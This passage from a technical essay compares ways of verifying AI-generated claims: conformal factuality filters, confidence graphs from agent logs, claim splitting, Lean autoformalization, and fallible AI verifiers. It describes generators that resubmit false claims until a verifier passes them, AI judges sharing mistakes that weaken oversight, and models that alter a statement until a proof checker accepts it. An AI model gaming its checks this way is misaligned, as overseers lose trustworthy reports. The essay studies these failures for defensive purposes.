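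A related proposal, the *epistemic stack*, divides the work into layers. The lowest layer collects observations and records who made them. Above it, one structure stores which evidence supports which claim, and another stores the debate, including replies and refutations. Judgments about trust are made in the top layer, where each reader or application can apply its own standards to the same records.

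This last feature is the main difference from Forethought's design, which puts reliability scores into the shared system but lets readers customise them. Keeping trust separate seems better for a claim graph. It is consistent with Rashkin and colleagues' definition, which separates what a source supports from whether the source is right. However, the lower layers can't be entirely neutral, because someone still has to decide that a passage supports a claim before the link is added.

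### The price rise

Suppose the article behind C3 contains this sentence: "The company raised its list prices by 8% on 1 July, according to a notice to customers." The claim should carry the article's address, that sentence, the retrieval date, and a hash of the saved page. A program can confirm that the page exists and contains the sentence. A person or a model must then decide whether "according to this article, the company's prices rose 8% on 1 July" is a fair reading, given that C3 omits the word "list".

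The article also points to an earlier source, the company's notice, so the next step should be to look for that notice. The company knows its own prices better than a reporter does, and the notice might exempt customers with long contracts. If nobody can find the notice, the graph should record that the chain stops at the article.

Even the notice shows only what the company announced. The invoices show what customers paid, so a recorded computation on the ledger would be better evidence of that than any article.

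C5, the claim that most of the growth came from higher prices, is harder to support with a citation. An interview in which the chief executive says so would pass all three checks, but her statement is a judgment about what would have happened at the old prices. A reader can't tell from the citation how often such judgments are right.

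## The case for calibrated probabilities

To find out how often such judgments are right, someone has to compare many of them with what turned out to be true. Supporters of calibrated probability would do this for every kind of claim, because evidence is rarely conclusive. A claim can pass a proof check, a replay or a citation check and still be false, and a reader who sees only "verified" can't tell how large that risk is. With a probability, the reader can weigh the risk against the stakes, and anyone can later count how often claims with that probability proved true. The designer of a claim graph should therefore measure how often the system is wrong and promise a maximum error rate rather than certainty.

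A measured error rate also covers the whole system. Koomullil has to name the assumptions in his trusted base, and he may miss one. Someone who compares 500 finished claims with the truth will count errors from every stage, including stages nobody thought to list. Proofs, replays and citations are still useful, because a system can give a higher probability to a claim that has passed one of them.

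### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a system's past errors to set a cut-off for new cases and requires no knowledge of how the system works. The user first chooses an acceptable error rate, α.

1. A language model answers n questions and splits each answer into claims.
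2. The system scores every claim. The score that worked best comes from asking the model the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers support the claim.
3. People label each claim true or false. For each question, a program then finds the *safe threshold*, the lowest cut-off such that nothing false remains at that cut-off or any higher one.
4. The program sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
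5. When a new question arrives, the system drops every claim that scores below this threshold, and the model merges the rest into an answer.

Suppose one answer contains two true claims, scored 0.9 and 0.6, and a false claim scored 0.7. Its safe threshold is just above 0.7, so the filter removes the true claim scored 0.6 along with the false one.

With 99 labelled questions and an error rate of 10%, step 4 gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the system uses the 90th smallest safe threshold. The guarantee is:

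1 − α ≤ P(every claim kept in a new answer is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Here the bounds are 90% and 91%. The proof uses the fact that the new question also has a safe threshold, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold the system uses, so every claim that survives the filter is true.

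The score can be anything, even a random number, and the lower bound still holds. A poor score makes the filter throw away more true claims. An empty answer also counts as correct, so a system could meet the guarantee by saying very little. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filter removed everything from a short biography of a Colombian athlete, and the user got only a suggestion to try a search engine.

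The filter usually left more than that. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. It raised the share of short biographies with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80%, while dropping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and dropped about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by dropping about a tenth. Newer models would presumably make fewer errors, but the theorem applies to any model.

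The guarantee covers whole answers, so it is hard to meet for a large graph. If a graph has 200 claims and their errors are independent, a 90% chance that none is false requires an error rate of about one claim in 1,900. A designer could instead promise that, in 90% of graphs, at least 95% of the claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto prove a version of their theorem for this weaker guarantee. They found that it let them keep few extra claims in their short answers, but it would probably help more in a long report.

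### An average over questions

The proof depends on *exchangeability*, which means the 99 old questions and the new one would be just as probable in any other order. Questions drawn at random from one large pool satisfy this. Exchangeability fails if users start asking about a new subject, or if the company replaces the model after setting the threshold. It also fails if someone trains the generator to score well on the filter, because the old labels then come from a model that made different mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a large change in the questions can void the guarantee.

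Even when exchangeability holds, the guaranteed 90% is an average over questions. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are about listed companies, and 95% of the filtered answers to those are free of errors. The rest are about private companies, which have little public information, and only 70% of those answers are free of errors. The overall rate is 90%, but someone who asks only about private companies gets an answer with errors 30% of the time. For the same reason, the 90% is not the probability that a particular answer, such as the revenue report, is free of errors. A reader who knows that the report's ledger is messy should put that probability lower.

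The average also covers different possible sets of labelled questions, so a designer who happens to label 99 easy ones will set the threshold too low and keep using it. Across thresholds set from 99 questions, the long-run success rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. When Mohri and Hashimoto set thresholds from 25 questions and tested them on another 25, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points, though some of that variation came from the small number of test questions.

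A designer can reduce the first problem by calibrating separately for each type of question, but then needs enough labelled examples of every type.

### When claims depend on one another

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter scores each claim separately, so it can delete a premise and keep the conclusion. If C3, the price rise, scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7, the filter removes C3 but may keep C4 and C5, which depend on it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example from the standard proof that √2 is irrational, where the step "p² is even" is justified only if the answer still contains the earlier step p² = 2q².

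Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) therefore set a stricter standard in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. An answer is *coherently factual* if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. They represent these relations in a *deducibility graph*. In an ideal graph, all the sound claims, and only those, would descend from a node for the background knowledge. Anyone who could build this graph would already know which claims to keep, so they would not need a filter.

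In practice, GPT-4o builds an approximate graph by listing which earlier claims each claim depends on. This graph doesn't show which claims are false, and GPT-4o may include unnecessary links, which cause some true claims to be lost. A missing link does more harm than an unnecessary one, as in Tether. The graph also can't show that either of two claims is enough to support a third, a limitation it shares with Sun and colleagues' weakest-link rule.

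For each possible cut-off, the new filter removes the claims that look too risky, then any claim that depends on a removed one. It then calibrates the cut-off as before, but requires the remaining claims to be coherently factual, not just true. In the revenue report, removing C3 would now also remove C4 and C5, leaving C1 and C2. The lower bound on reliability doesn't depend on the quality of the graphs, as long as the labels are right. If GPT-4o draws bad graphs, the filter should remove more claims rather than fall below that bound.

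On MATH, a set of competition math problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its targets by this stricter standard. GPT-4 also made fewer errors when it built on the coherent answers. It got 28% of the problems wrong before filtering. When the researchers gave it back its filtered answers and asked it to fill the gaps, the error rate fell to 11% with the coherent filter and 17% with Mohri and Hashimoto's, with both filters set to a target error rate of 10%.

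The method did less well outside mathematics. On FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems, the results deviated from the targets, either because the graphs were wrong or because the labels relied on those graphs. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, since a person's birthplace, for example, doesn't follow from their profession. GPT-4o also did poorly on long answers with many claims, a serious weakness for a method meant for claim graphs. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same kind of graph to scientific text that a model itself corrects.

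### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

Conformal methods need labelled answers and give a guarantee about a pool of answers as a whole. Someone deciding whether to accept one piece of work from an AI agent may have no labels and want a probability for that piece. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) calculates that probability from the log of a single run.

Their graph starts from the claim that the agent accomplished its task. A language model splits this into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient. For a bug fix, these might include the claims that the agent fixed the reported bug and that it introduced no new ones. The model then attaches evidence from the log to the smallest claims and marks whether each item supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. For example, the log may show that the repaired function gave the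 right output but the agent gave up on the project's full test suite. In separate calls, a model estimates the probability that each of the smallest claims is true, and the program multiplies the results to get the probability that the task succeeded.

King and colleagues tested this on 2,094 runs with known outcomes. They measured *calibration error* by sorting the runs into ten groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its runs that succeeded. They also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares the graphs with directly asking the same small open model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how likely the run was to have succeeded.

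| Type of task | Runs that succeeded | Calibration error, asking directly | Calibration error, graph | AUROC, asking directly | AUROC, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 39% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Long tasks with supplied instructions (SkillsBench) | 49% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

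The graphs greatly reduce calibration error but are no better overall at telling good runs from bad ones. Giving every software repair a 73% chance, the average success rate, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which repairs to accept. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell good runs from bad, and lower is better. The graphs score 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks, while giving every run its benchmark's average success rate would score 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The graphs have the advantage of not needing labelled runs, which are required to calculate those averages.

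Most of the improvement comes from the multiplication. On the development data, the calibration error was 0.35 when the model saw the finished graph and gave a single probability, but 0.10 when it scored the smallest claims separately and the program multiplied the scores. Language models tend to be overconfident about their work, and multiplying several numbers below 1 lowers the result. In one run, where an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance, the graph gave each of the main conditions a probability between 0.93 and 0.96, but gave the whole task only 0.58.

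How well this correction works depends on the model that does the scoring. With GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Qwen, the graphs gave office workflows an average confidence of 15%, but 39% of the workflows succeeded. The calibration in the table may therefore be due partly to a coincidental match between Qwen's overconfidence and the number of claims in a typical graph. The match did hold for two other agent systems, however. When Qwen scored their software repairs, the calibration error was 0.05 for Codex and 0.11 for Claude Code.

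The graph is more useful for finding out why a number is low. In another run, an agent tried to create a support case with a status the system didn't allow, saw the error and corrected it. The graph recorded the error but not the correction, so the claim about following policy got 0.10 and the whole task got 0.08, even though the task had succeeded. A person who traced the low number to the cited step could find the correction and overrule the estimate. King and colleagues say the estimates are not guarantees.

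### Scoring the arguments of 104 papers

*Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to research papers. A language model turns each paper into a graph of up to 16 nodes, such as hypotheses, methods, results and conclusions. AI agents then search the web and rate each node on six qualities, including the credibility of its sources and the rigour of its methods. A weak node lowers the scores of the nodes that depend on it. The paper's overall score depends partly on its strongest chain from a hypothesis to a conclusion.

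The researchers compared these scores with labels of good, neutral or bad for 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology. A good paper scored higher than a bad one about 76% of the time, and the rank correlation with the labels was about 0.40. But they had tuned the scoring weights on the same 104 papers, so the figures would probably be lower for new ones. A final round of tuning raised the 76% to 77%, an increase that Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting. The labels were quick overall judgments, and the researchers didn't compare the scores with a simpler method, such as asking a model to rate each paper directly.

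The score also isn't a probability. Nobody has shown that 70% of the papers with a score of 0.7 hold up. For now, it can help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but it doesn't measure how much a reader should believe a paper.

### The objection from safety engineering

Engineers have tried to calculate confidence in structured arguments since the 1990s. In some industries, a company that wants to operate a dangerous system must submit a *safety case*, which combines evidence such as test reports with an *assurance argument* that the system is safe enough. An assessor must decide whether the argument is strong enough, and a single number for overall confidence would make that decision easier.

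Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published techniques for calculating how confident to be in an assurance argument. They first tried to reproduce each technique's worked example, then looked for a similar case in which the technique gave an implausible result. They found such a case for nine of the twelve.

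For example, one of the techniques calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. With equal weights, a perfect specification and a worthless proof would score about the middle of the scale, even though a worthless proof is no evidence that the computation is correct.

Graydon and Holloway object even more strongly to the lack of testing. Only two of the twelve techniques had been assessed empirically. The inventors of the rest typically offered an example with a believable answer, which is little evidence that the technique will work in the next case. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these numbers to approve a critical system until controlled experiments or historical studies support them.

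Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply with a new method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They no longer recommend their earlier method for general use. It multiplied the confidence in each sub-claim, as King and colleagues do, and they concede that the result is always very low and hardly depends on the argument. Their new rules depend on why a step has several sub-claims. For example, if testing and code analysis look for the same faults in different ways, having both should raise confidence above what either gives alone.

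Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the new method is immune to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is useful, but it isn't the experiment that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby are more persuasive when they argue that assessors should use probabilities last, after checking that the argument is logically sound and looking for ways to defeat it. Assessors then use the probabilities to see where doubt remains and whether more evidence is worth gathering.

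They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk, while engineers had serious worries that the estimates did not reflect.

The methods for AI output are better tested, because their inventors compared the results with known outcomes. Such testing works for routine questions, where mistakes are common and someone can label a few hundred answers, but not for rare disasters. Even three million runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a million.

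### Who decides what was true

Every error rate in this approach depends on labels. Anyone can label C2 by doing the division, and a labeller could check C3 by looking up the company's notice to customers. But a labeller who reads C5 as a claim about what customers would have bought at the old prices has nothing to check it against.

Mohri and Hashimoto's labellers could call a claim factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. The first two labels counted as correct and the last two as errors. C5 would therefore have counted as correct if a labeller took it as a matter of opinion (subjective) or a statement about arithmetic (factual), but as an error if the labeller thought it was unverifiable. The measured error rate for claims like C5 can change a lot depending on how labellers read them, even if the system's answers stay the same.

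## Whether the checked statement means what the sentence says

Labellers can disagree about C5 because they have to decide what it means before judging whether it is true. Every other check involves a similar decision. A proof checker tests a formula, a replay runs a query, and a citation check compares a source with one claim taken out of a paragraph. In each case a person or, more often, a language model has rewritten the original sentence. If the rewriting changed the meaning, a passed check is no evidence for the sentence in the report.

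This is the first point on which the four views conflict. Supporters of formal proof accept a difficult translation because the check that follows is almost certain. Supporters of cited sources keep the claim in ordinary words, which makes the translation easy but leaves the check dependent on judgment. Which approach is better depends on how often each kind of translation goes wrong.

### Splitting text into claims

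The first widely used method for checking AI-generated text claim by claim came from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. A language model splits an answer into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each, and a second step looks each one up in a chosen source. The score of an answer y is:

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

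A system's score is the average over the questions it answers. Min and colleagues wanted units smaller than a sentence because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. On short biographies checked against Wikipedia, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those models are long out of date, but later methods kept the two steps.

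The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself, and that all facts matter equally. Biographies roughly fit these assumptions, but the revenue report doesn't, because its conclusion, C5, matters more than its other claims. If only C5 is false, the report still scores 80%.

The score also depends on how the text is split into claims, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) showed. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that counting supported claims rewards a model for repeatedly paraphrasing the same fact. Five extra paraphrases of C1 would raise the revenue report's score from 80% to 90%, even though C5 would still be false.

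Splitting can damage a claim in several ways. The first three examples below come from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025).

| Damage | Original | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | On a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith supported government regulations. | John Smith supports government regulations. |
| Dropped qualifier | Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. | Miller has been described as an architect. |
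| Ambiguity | AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. | Either both companies did both, or each did one. |
| Lost connection | Revenue grew because prices rose. | Revenue grew. Prices rose. |

In the second example, a checker could find a building architect called Miller and mark the claim as supported. In the last, both small claims can be true and well sourced even though the word the argument depended on is missing. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists".

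Claimify works in three stages. A model first removes content that can't be verified. It then checks for ambiguity and discards any sentence that readers would probably interpret differently even with the surrounding text. Finally, it splits what remains into separate claims and puts any context it has inferred in brackets, so readers can see which words the author didn't write.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, mostly with a model as judge. Claimify captured 87.6% of the verifiable details, and 99.0% of its claims followed from the original text. To test for missing context, they compared each claim with a version that had all its context restored, and searched for evidence on both. About 81% of claims passed this test. For about 12%, the short and full versions got different verdicts, and for about 8%, the evidence for the short version didn't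 support the full one.

Some of those mismatches may only reflect different search results. But three rival methods scored about 78% on the same test, so the problem is not unique to Claimify. Claimify also often fails to notice when a sentence lacks a date it needs. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check it without knowing the period.

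### How small a claim should be

Smaller claims don't reliably make checking more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports no consistent gain across verifiers, and *CREDENCE* (2026) summarizes that work as showing that the best claim size depends on the verifier. Claims can also be too large. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to pass a claim with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them.

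Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured how accuracy changes when a rigid scheme splits each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, the small open model Gemma2-9B judged 88.7% of claims correctly when given the whole claims and 61.1% when given the pieces. When the model then compared the evidence it had found with the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and test where splitting had lowered accuracy, this step recovered about half of the loss. A claim graph could do the same with little extra work by storing the original sentence with each claim. The pieces would help to find evidence, and the verifier would judge the whole sentence.

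There is evidence that good splitters do little damage. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers about veterinary medicine, had problems in 11 of the 120 passages its builders examined, and correcting them changed the scores by 0.006 on average. The effect on a graph could be larger, because five of the 11 problems were slight changes of meaning, which can spread to every claim that depends on the altered one. *TriQua* (2026) reduces this risk by storing a basic fact together with its qualifiers.

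### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Anyone translating a statement into a formal language has to settle everything the author left unsaid. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an algebra textbook in which F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. In ProofNet, a collection of theorems with expert-approved Lean versions, the Lean version of one of the book's theorems covered only the complex numbers. A proof of that version could be valid and still leave the real case unproved. A second group of experts later caught the mistake.

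Other mistranslations turn a true statement into a false one. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to translate the fact that a nonempty set G of n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is true because G contains some matrix A and its inverse, so it also contains their product, the identity.

The agent's Lean version appears to match the textbook word for word, but it omits the textbook's unstated assumption that the matrices are invertible. Lean's mathematical library defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, so that every matrix has one. Suppose G contains only the zero matrix. The product 0 × 0 and the "inverse" of 0 are both 0, which is in G. So G meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity.

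The Lean version is false, so nobody could prove it, but a generator could prove its negation. A claim graph would then mark a true claim as refuted, with a valid proof attached. The error is also easy to miss. One of two model judges gave the translation 10 out of 10, and so did one of three human reviewers.

*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this *error induction*, and calls the reverse *silent correction*, where a false step becomes a true one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, produced a silent correction on purpose. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof,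 even though the written proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the translation proves the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, the model has to depart from the argument to get a proof that Lean accepts.

Hansen's objection to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof rests on departures of the same kind. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds m derivatives of a function by m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5, and it reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof supports the final theorem but leaves the paper's intermediate steps unchecked. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. A claim graph could mark the theorem as "verified", but not the lemmas as written.

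Translating the Lean proof back into English and comparing the two texts doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check the second translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case. Ordinary texts may be much easier, but how much easier has to be measured.

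### How often formal translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave eight systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean, without proving them. A translation *compiles* if Lean accepts it as well formed. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for preserving the original meaning.

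The most successful of the eight was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). Three people reviewed the other 67 without knowing the judges' verdicts, and at least two of the three judged 54 of them wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

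Lean's error messages made GPT-5.2 far more useful, but they also caused some of the mismatches between its translations and the textbook. Without tools, 54 of its translations compiled and the judges accepted 45. When it could read the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled without being accepted rose from 9 to 76. Some of the model's repairs replaced the textbook's statement with a different one that Lean would accept.

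Newer models seem much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra compiled 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 96.0%. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations. A closer review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of them and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. But nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen these public textbooks in training. The review method had also missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed earlier. Translation may be close to reliable for short statements about standard mathematical objects, but terms like "prices", "growth" and "came from" have no agreed definitions in any library.

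### Catching the errors

On a random sample of 59 translations from another system, the two judges' verdicts matched the majority of human reviewers 54 times. People rejected 2 of the 46 translations that the judges had accepted. That is a respectable record, but rejections become less informative as translators improve. Suppose that a share e of compiling translations is wrong, and that the judge wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones and wrongly accepts a share m of the bad ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is:

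e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a check rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the share of its rejections that are real errors depends on how many translations are wrong. That share is 79% when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong.

*FaithSieve* (2026) has a model judge score five aspects of a translation, such as whether the objects are the same and whether an implication runs in the right direction. The translation must pass on each critical aspect as well as on the total score, so a high total can't make up for a reversed implication.

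In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) test a translation by how it relates to other statements. A model lists statements that should follow from the original theorem or imply it, and Lean is used to try to prove those implications. They report that their method catches 89.6% of altered translations, compared with 63.3% for a model judge, and wrongly flags 3.0% of good ones. These figures come from their own benchmark. The method also depends on a model to translate the test statements.

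A deeper problem with the method is that if Lean can prove two theorems, it can also prove that each implies the other, however unrelated they are. A proof of "if A then B" may ignore A and simply prove B. The test can tell one true theorem from another only because each attempt has a time limit (30 seconds by default), so the reported detection rate needs independent replication. When Zhang and colleagues used Lean to compare translations, they avoided this problem by also checking that the proof of "if A then B" used A.

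Finding the exact mismatch between an informal statement and its Lean version is harder than judging whether the two match. Feng and colleagues had people mark 4,982 correspondences between phrases in 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements, then asked eight models to find the mismatches. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 47.8% on a measure that combines how many mismatches a model found with how many of its reports were right. Roughly correct locations earned only partial credit, so the model noticed problems more often than this score suggests. But it found every mismatch in only 4.5% of the pairs that had two or more.

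When Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text, some pairs became impossible to judge, and the best model recognised this in only 28.2% of those cases. This is more serious for claim graphs than their other result, because a graph that stores claims without their context is open to the same error.

### The missing word "list"

C3 turns the article's 8% rise in *list* prices into an 8% rise in prices. Suppose customers used to pay the full list price, and in July the company began giving discounts averaging 4.6% to keep them. The prices customers paid would then have risen by only about 3%, since 1.08 × 0.954 is about 1.03.

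C3 can still pass all three citation checks if a lenient verifier accepts "prices" as a fair summary of "list prices". Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support allows this because it lets the user choose how confident a reader must be.

C4 then passes exactly, whether as a calculation or as a Lean theorem, because both assume the 8%. With the prices customers actually paid, the calculation is 1.123/1.03 − 1, which gives volume growth of about 9.0%.

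That reverses C5, because most of the growth came from selling more. Of the 12.3 points of revenue growth, the price rise alone now accounts for 3.0, the volume rise alone for 9.0, and the two together for the remaining 0.3. C5 still follows from C3 and C4 as the graph states them, so every claim can have the status "verified" even though the conclusion is false.

| Rise in prices paid | Volume growth | Larger contribution |
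|---|---|---|
| 8% (no discounts) | 4.0% | Price |
| 6.0% | 6.0% | Equal |
| 3% | 9.0% | Volume |
| 0% (discounts cancel the rise) | 12.3% | Volume |

An average discount of only about 1.9% off the new list prices would make the two contributions equal, and a larger one would make C5 false.

Calibration might not catch the mistake either. A labeller who checks C3 against the article will probably mark it true, and the measured error rate will then leave out this kind of error.

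A supporter of cited sources can say that anyone who reads the passage next to C3 will notice the missing word. A supporter of formal proof can reply that a careful translation would give list prices and prices paid different names. C4 would then follow from C3 only with a further premise, that the two rose together, and the graph would show that this premise has no evidence. The strength of this reply seems to depend on how careful the translator is, and a model that reads "list prices" as "prices" in English will probably use one name for both in Lean.

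Either way, the easiest repair is to keep the word "list" in C3 and add the missing premise as a separate claim, marked unverified. The ledger's invoices could then confirm or refute that premise.

### A blind comparison

An experiment could decide which translation is safer. The organisers would take a random sample of sentences from AI-generated reports, with the surrounding text, and pair each with the statement that the system actually checked, whether a short claim, a query or a Lean theorem. People who wrote neither would judge the pairs without knowing which system produced them or whether the check passed. For each pair, they would try to describe a situation in which one is true and the other false, such as a discount in the case of C3.

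Readers of Lean would need different skills from readers of short claims, so the organisers should plant some altered pairs in each group to measure how many errors the readers miss. Each pair also needs several readers, because Zhang and colleagues' reviewers, judging textbook mathematics, agreed on only 76% to 91% of cases, depending on which two were compared. The sample has to be fairly large, since even finding no mismatches in 300 pairs could not rule out a mismatch rate of just under 1%.

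The result should be considered together with the error rate of the check itself. Suppose formal translation changes the meaning of 5% of sentences and the proof checker never errs. Then 95% of the sentences that pass have real support. If splitting changes the meaning of only 1%, but the verifier is wrong about one in five of the citations it accepts, the figure is about 79%, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. Formal proof would then be more reliable for the sentences it can express, but with a mistranslation rate of 27%, like that of the GPT-5.2 agent, its figure would drop to 73% and it would be less reliable.

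## Whether a fallible verifier can vouch for a fallible generator

A verifier's error rate also depends on which generator produced the claims. Most sentences in a report have no deterministic checker, so a model has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. That model is usually a language model trained on much the same text as the generator, so it may overlook the mistakes the generator tends to make.

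This is the second point on which the four views conflict. Supporters of formal proof and recorded computation would leave such claims unverified, because checking one unreliable model with another gives no guarantee. Supporters of cited sources and calibrated probability reply that a verifier only has to catch enough false claims, and that people can measure how many it catches.

### How many false claims get through

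Suppose a generator writes 200 claims, 40 of them false, and a verifier passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Then 152 true claims and 8 false ones pass, so 5% of the claims marked "verified" are false, compared with 20% before the check. A second verifier of the same quality changes nothing if it errs on the same claims as the first, but if it errs independently, it passes only 1.6 of those 8 false claims on average, and the share of false claims drops to about 1.1%.

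Real pairs of verifiers fall somewhere between. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both verifiers pass a false claim is then 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8. With the same correlation for their mistakes on true claims, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | False claims that pass both | Share of verified claims that are false |
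|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.1% |
| 0.07 | 2.0 | 1.4% |
| 0.56 | 5.2 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 5.0% |

The two middle values are correlations that researchers have measured between AI judges.

Retries do more damage. If a generator can submit a false claim ten times, changing the wording or evidence each time, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being accepted, the claim gets through 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A generator that did this with every claim would get about 36 of the 40 false ones accepted. About 18% of the verified claims would then be false, nearly the same share as with no verifier.

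A generator that replaces a rejected claim with a fresh answer does much less harm. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) shows that if a generator keeps producing new answers until the verifier accepts one, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example above, precision is 95%. In tests on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, the paper's formula predicted the actual improvement well.

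But the 95% is an average, and the figure is much lower for hard questions. If the generator gets a question right only 5% of the time, the same verifier will end up accepting a wrong answer four times out of five. A claim graph should therefore limit attempts and keep the rejected ones, so that readers can see whether a claim passed on the first try or the tenth.

### Verifiers that share mistakes

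Using a different model as the verifier may not be a sufficient precaution. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

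Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, at least on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between the two models.

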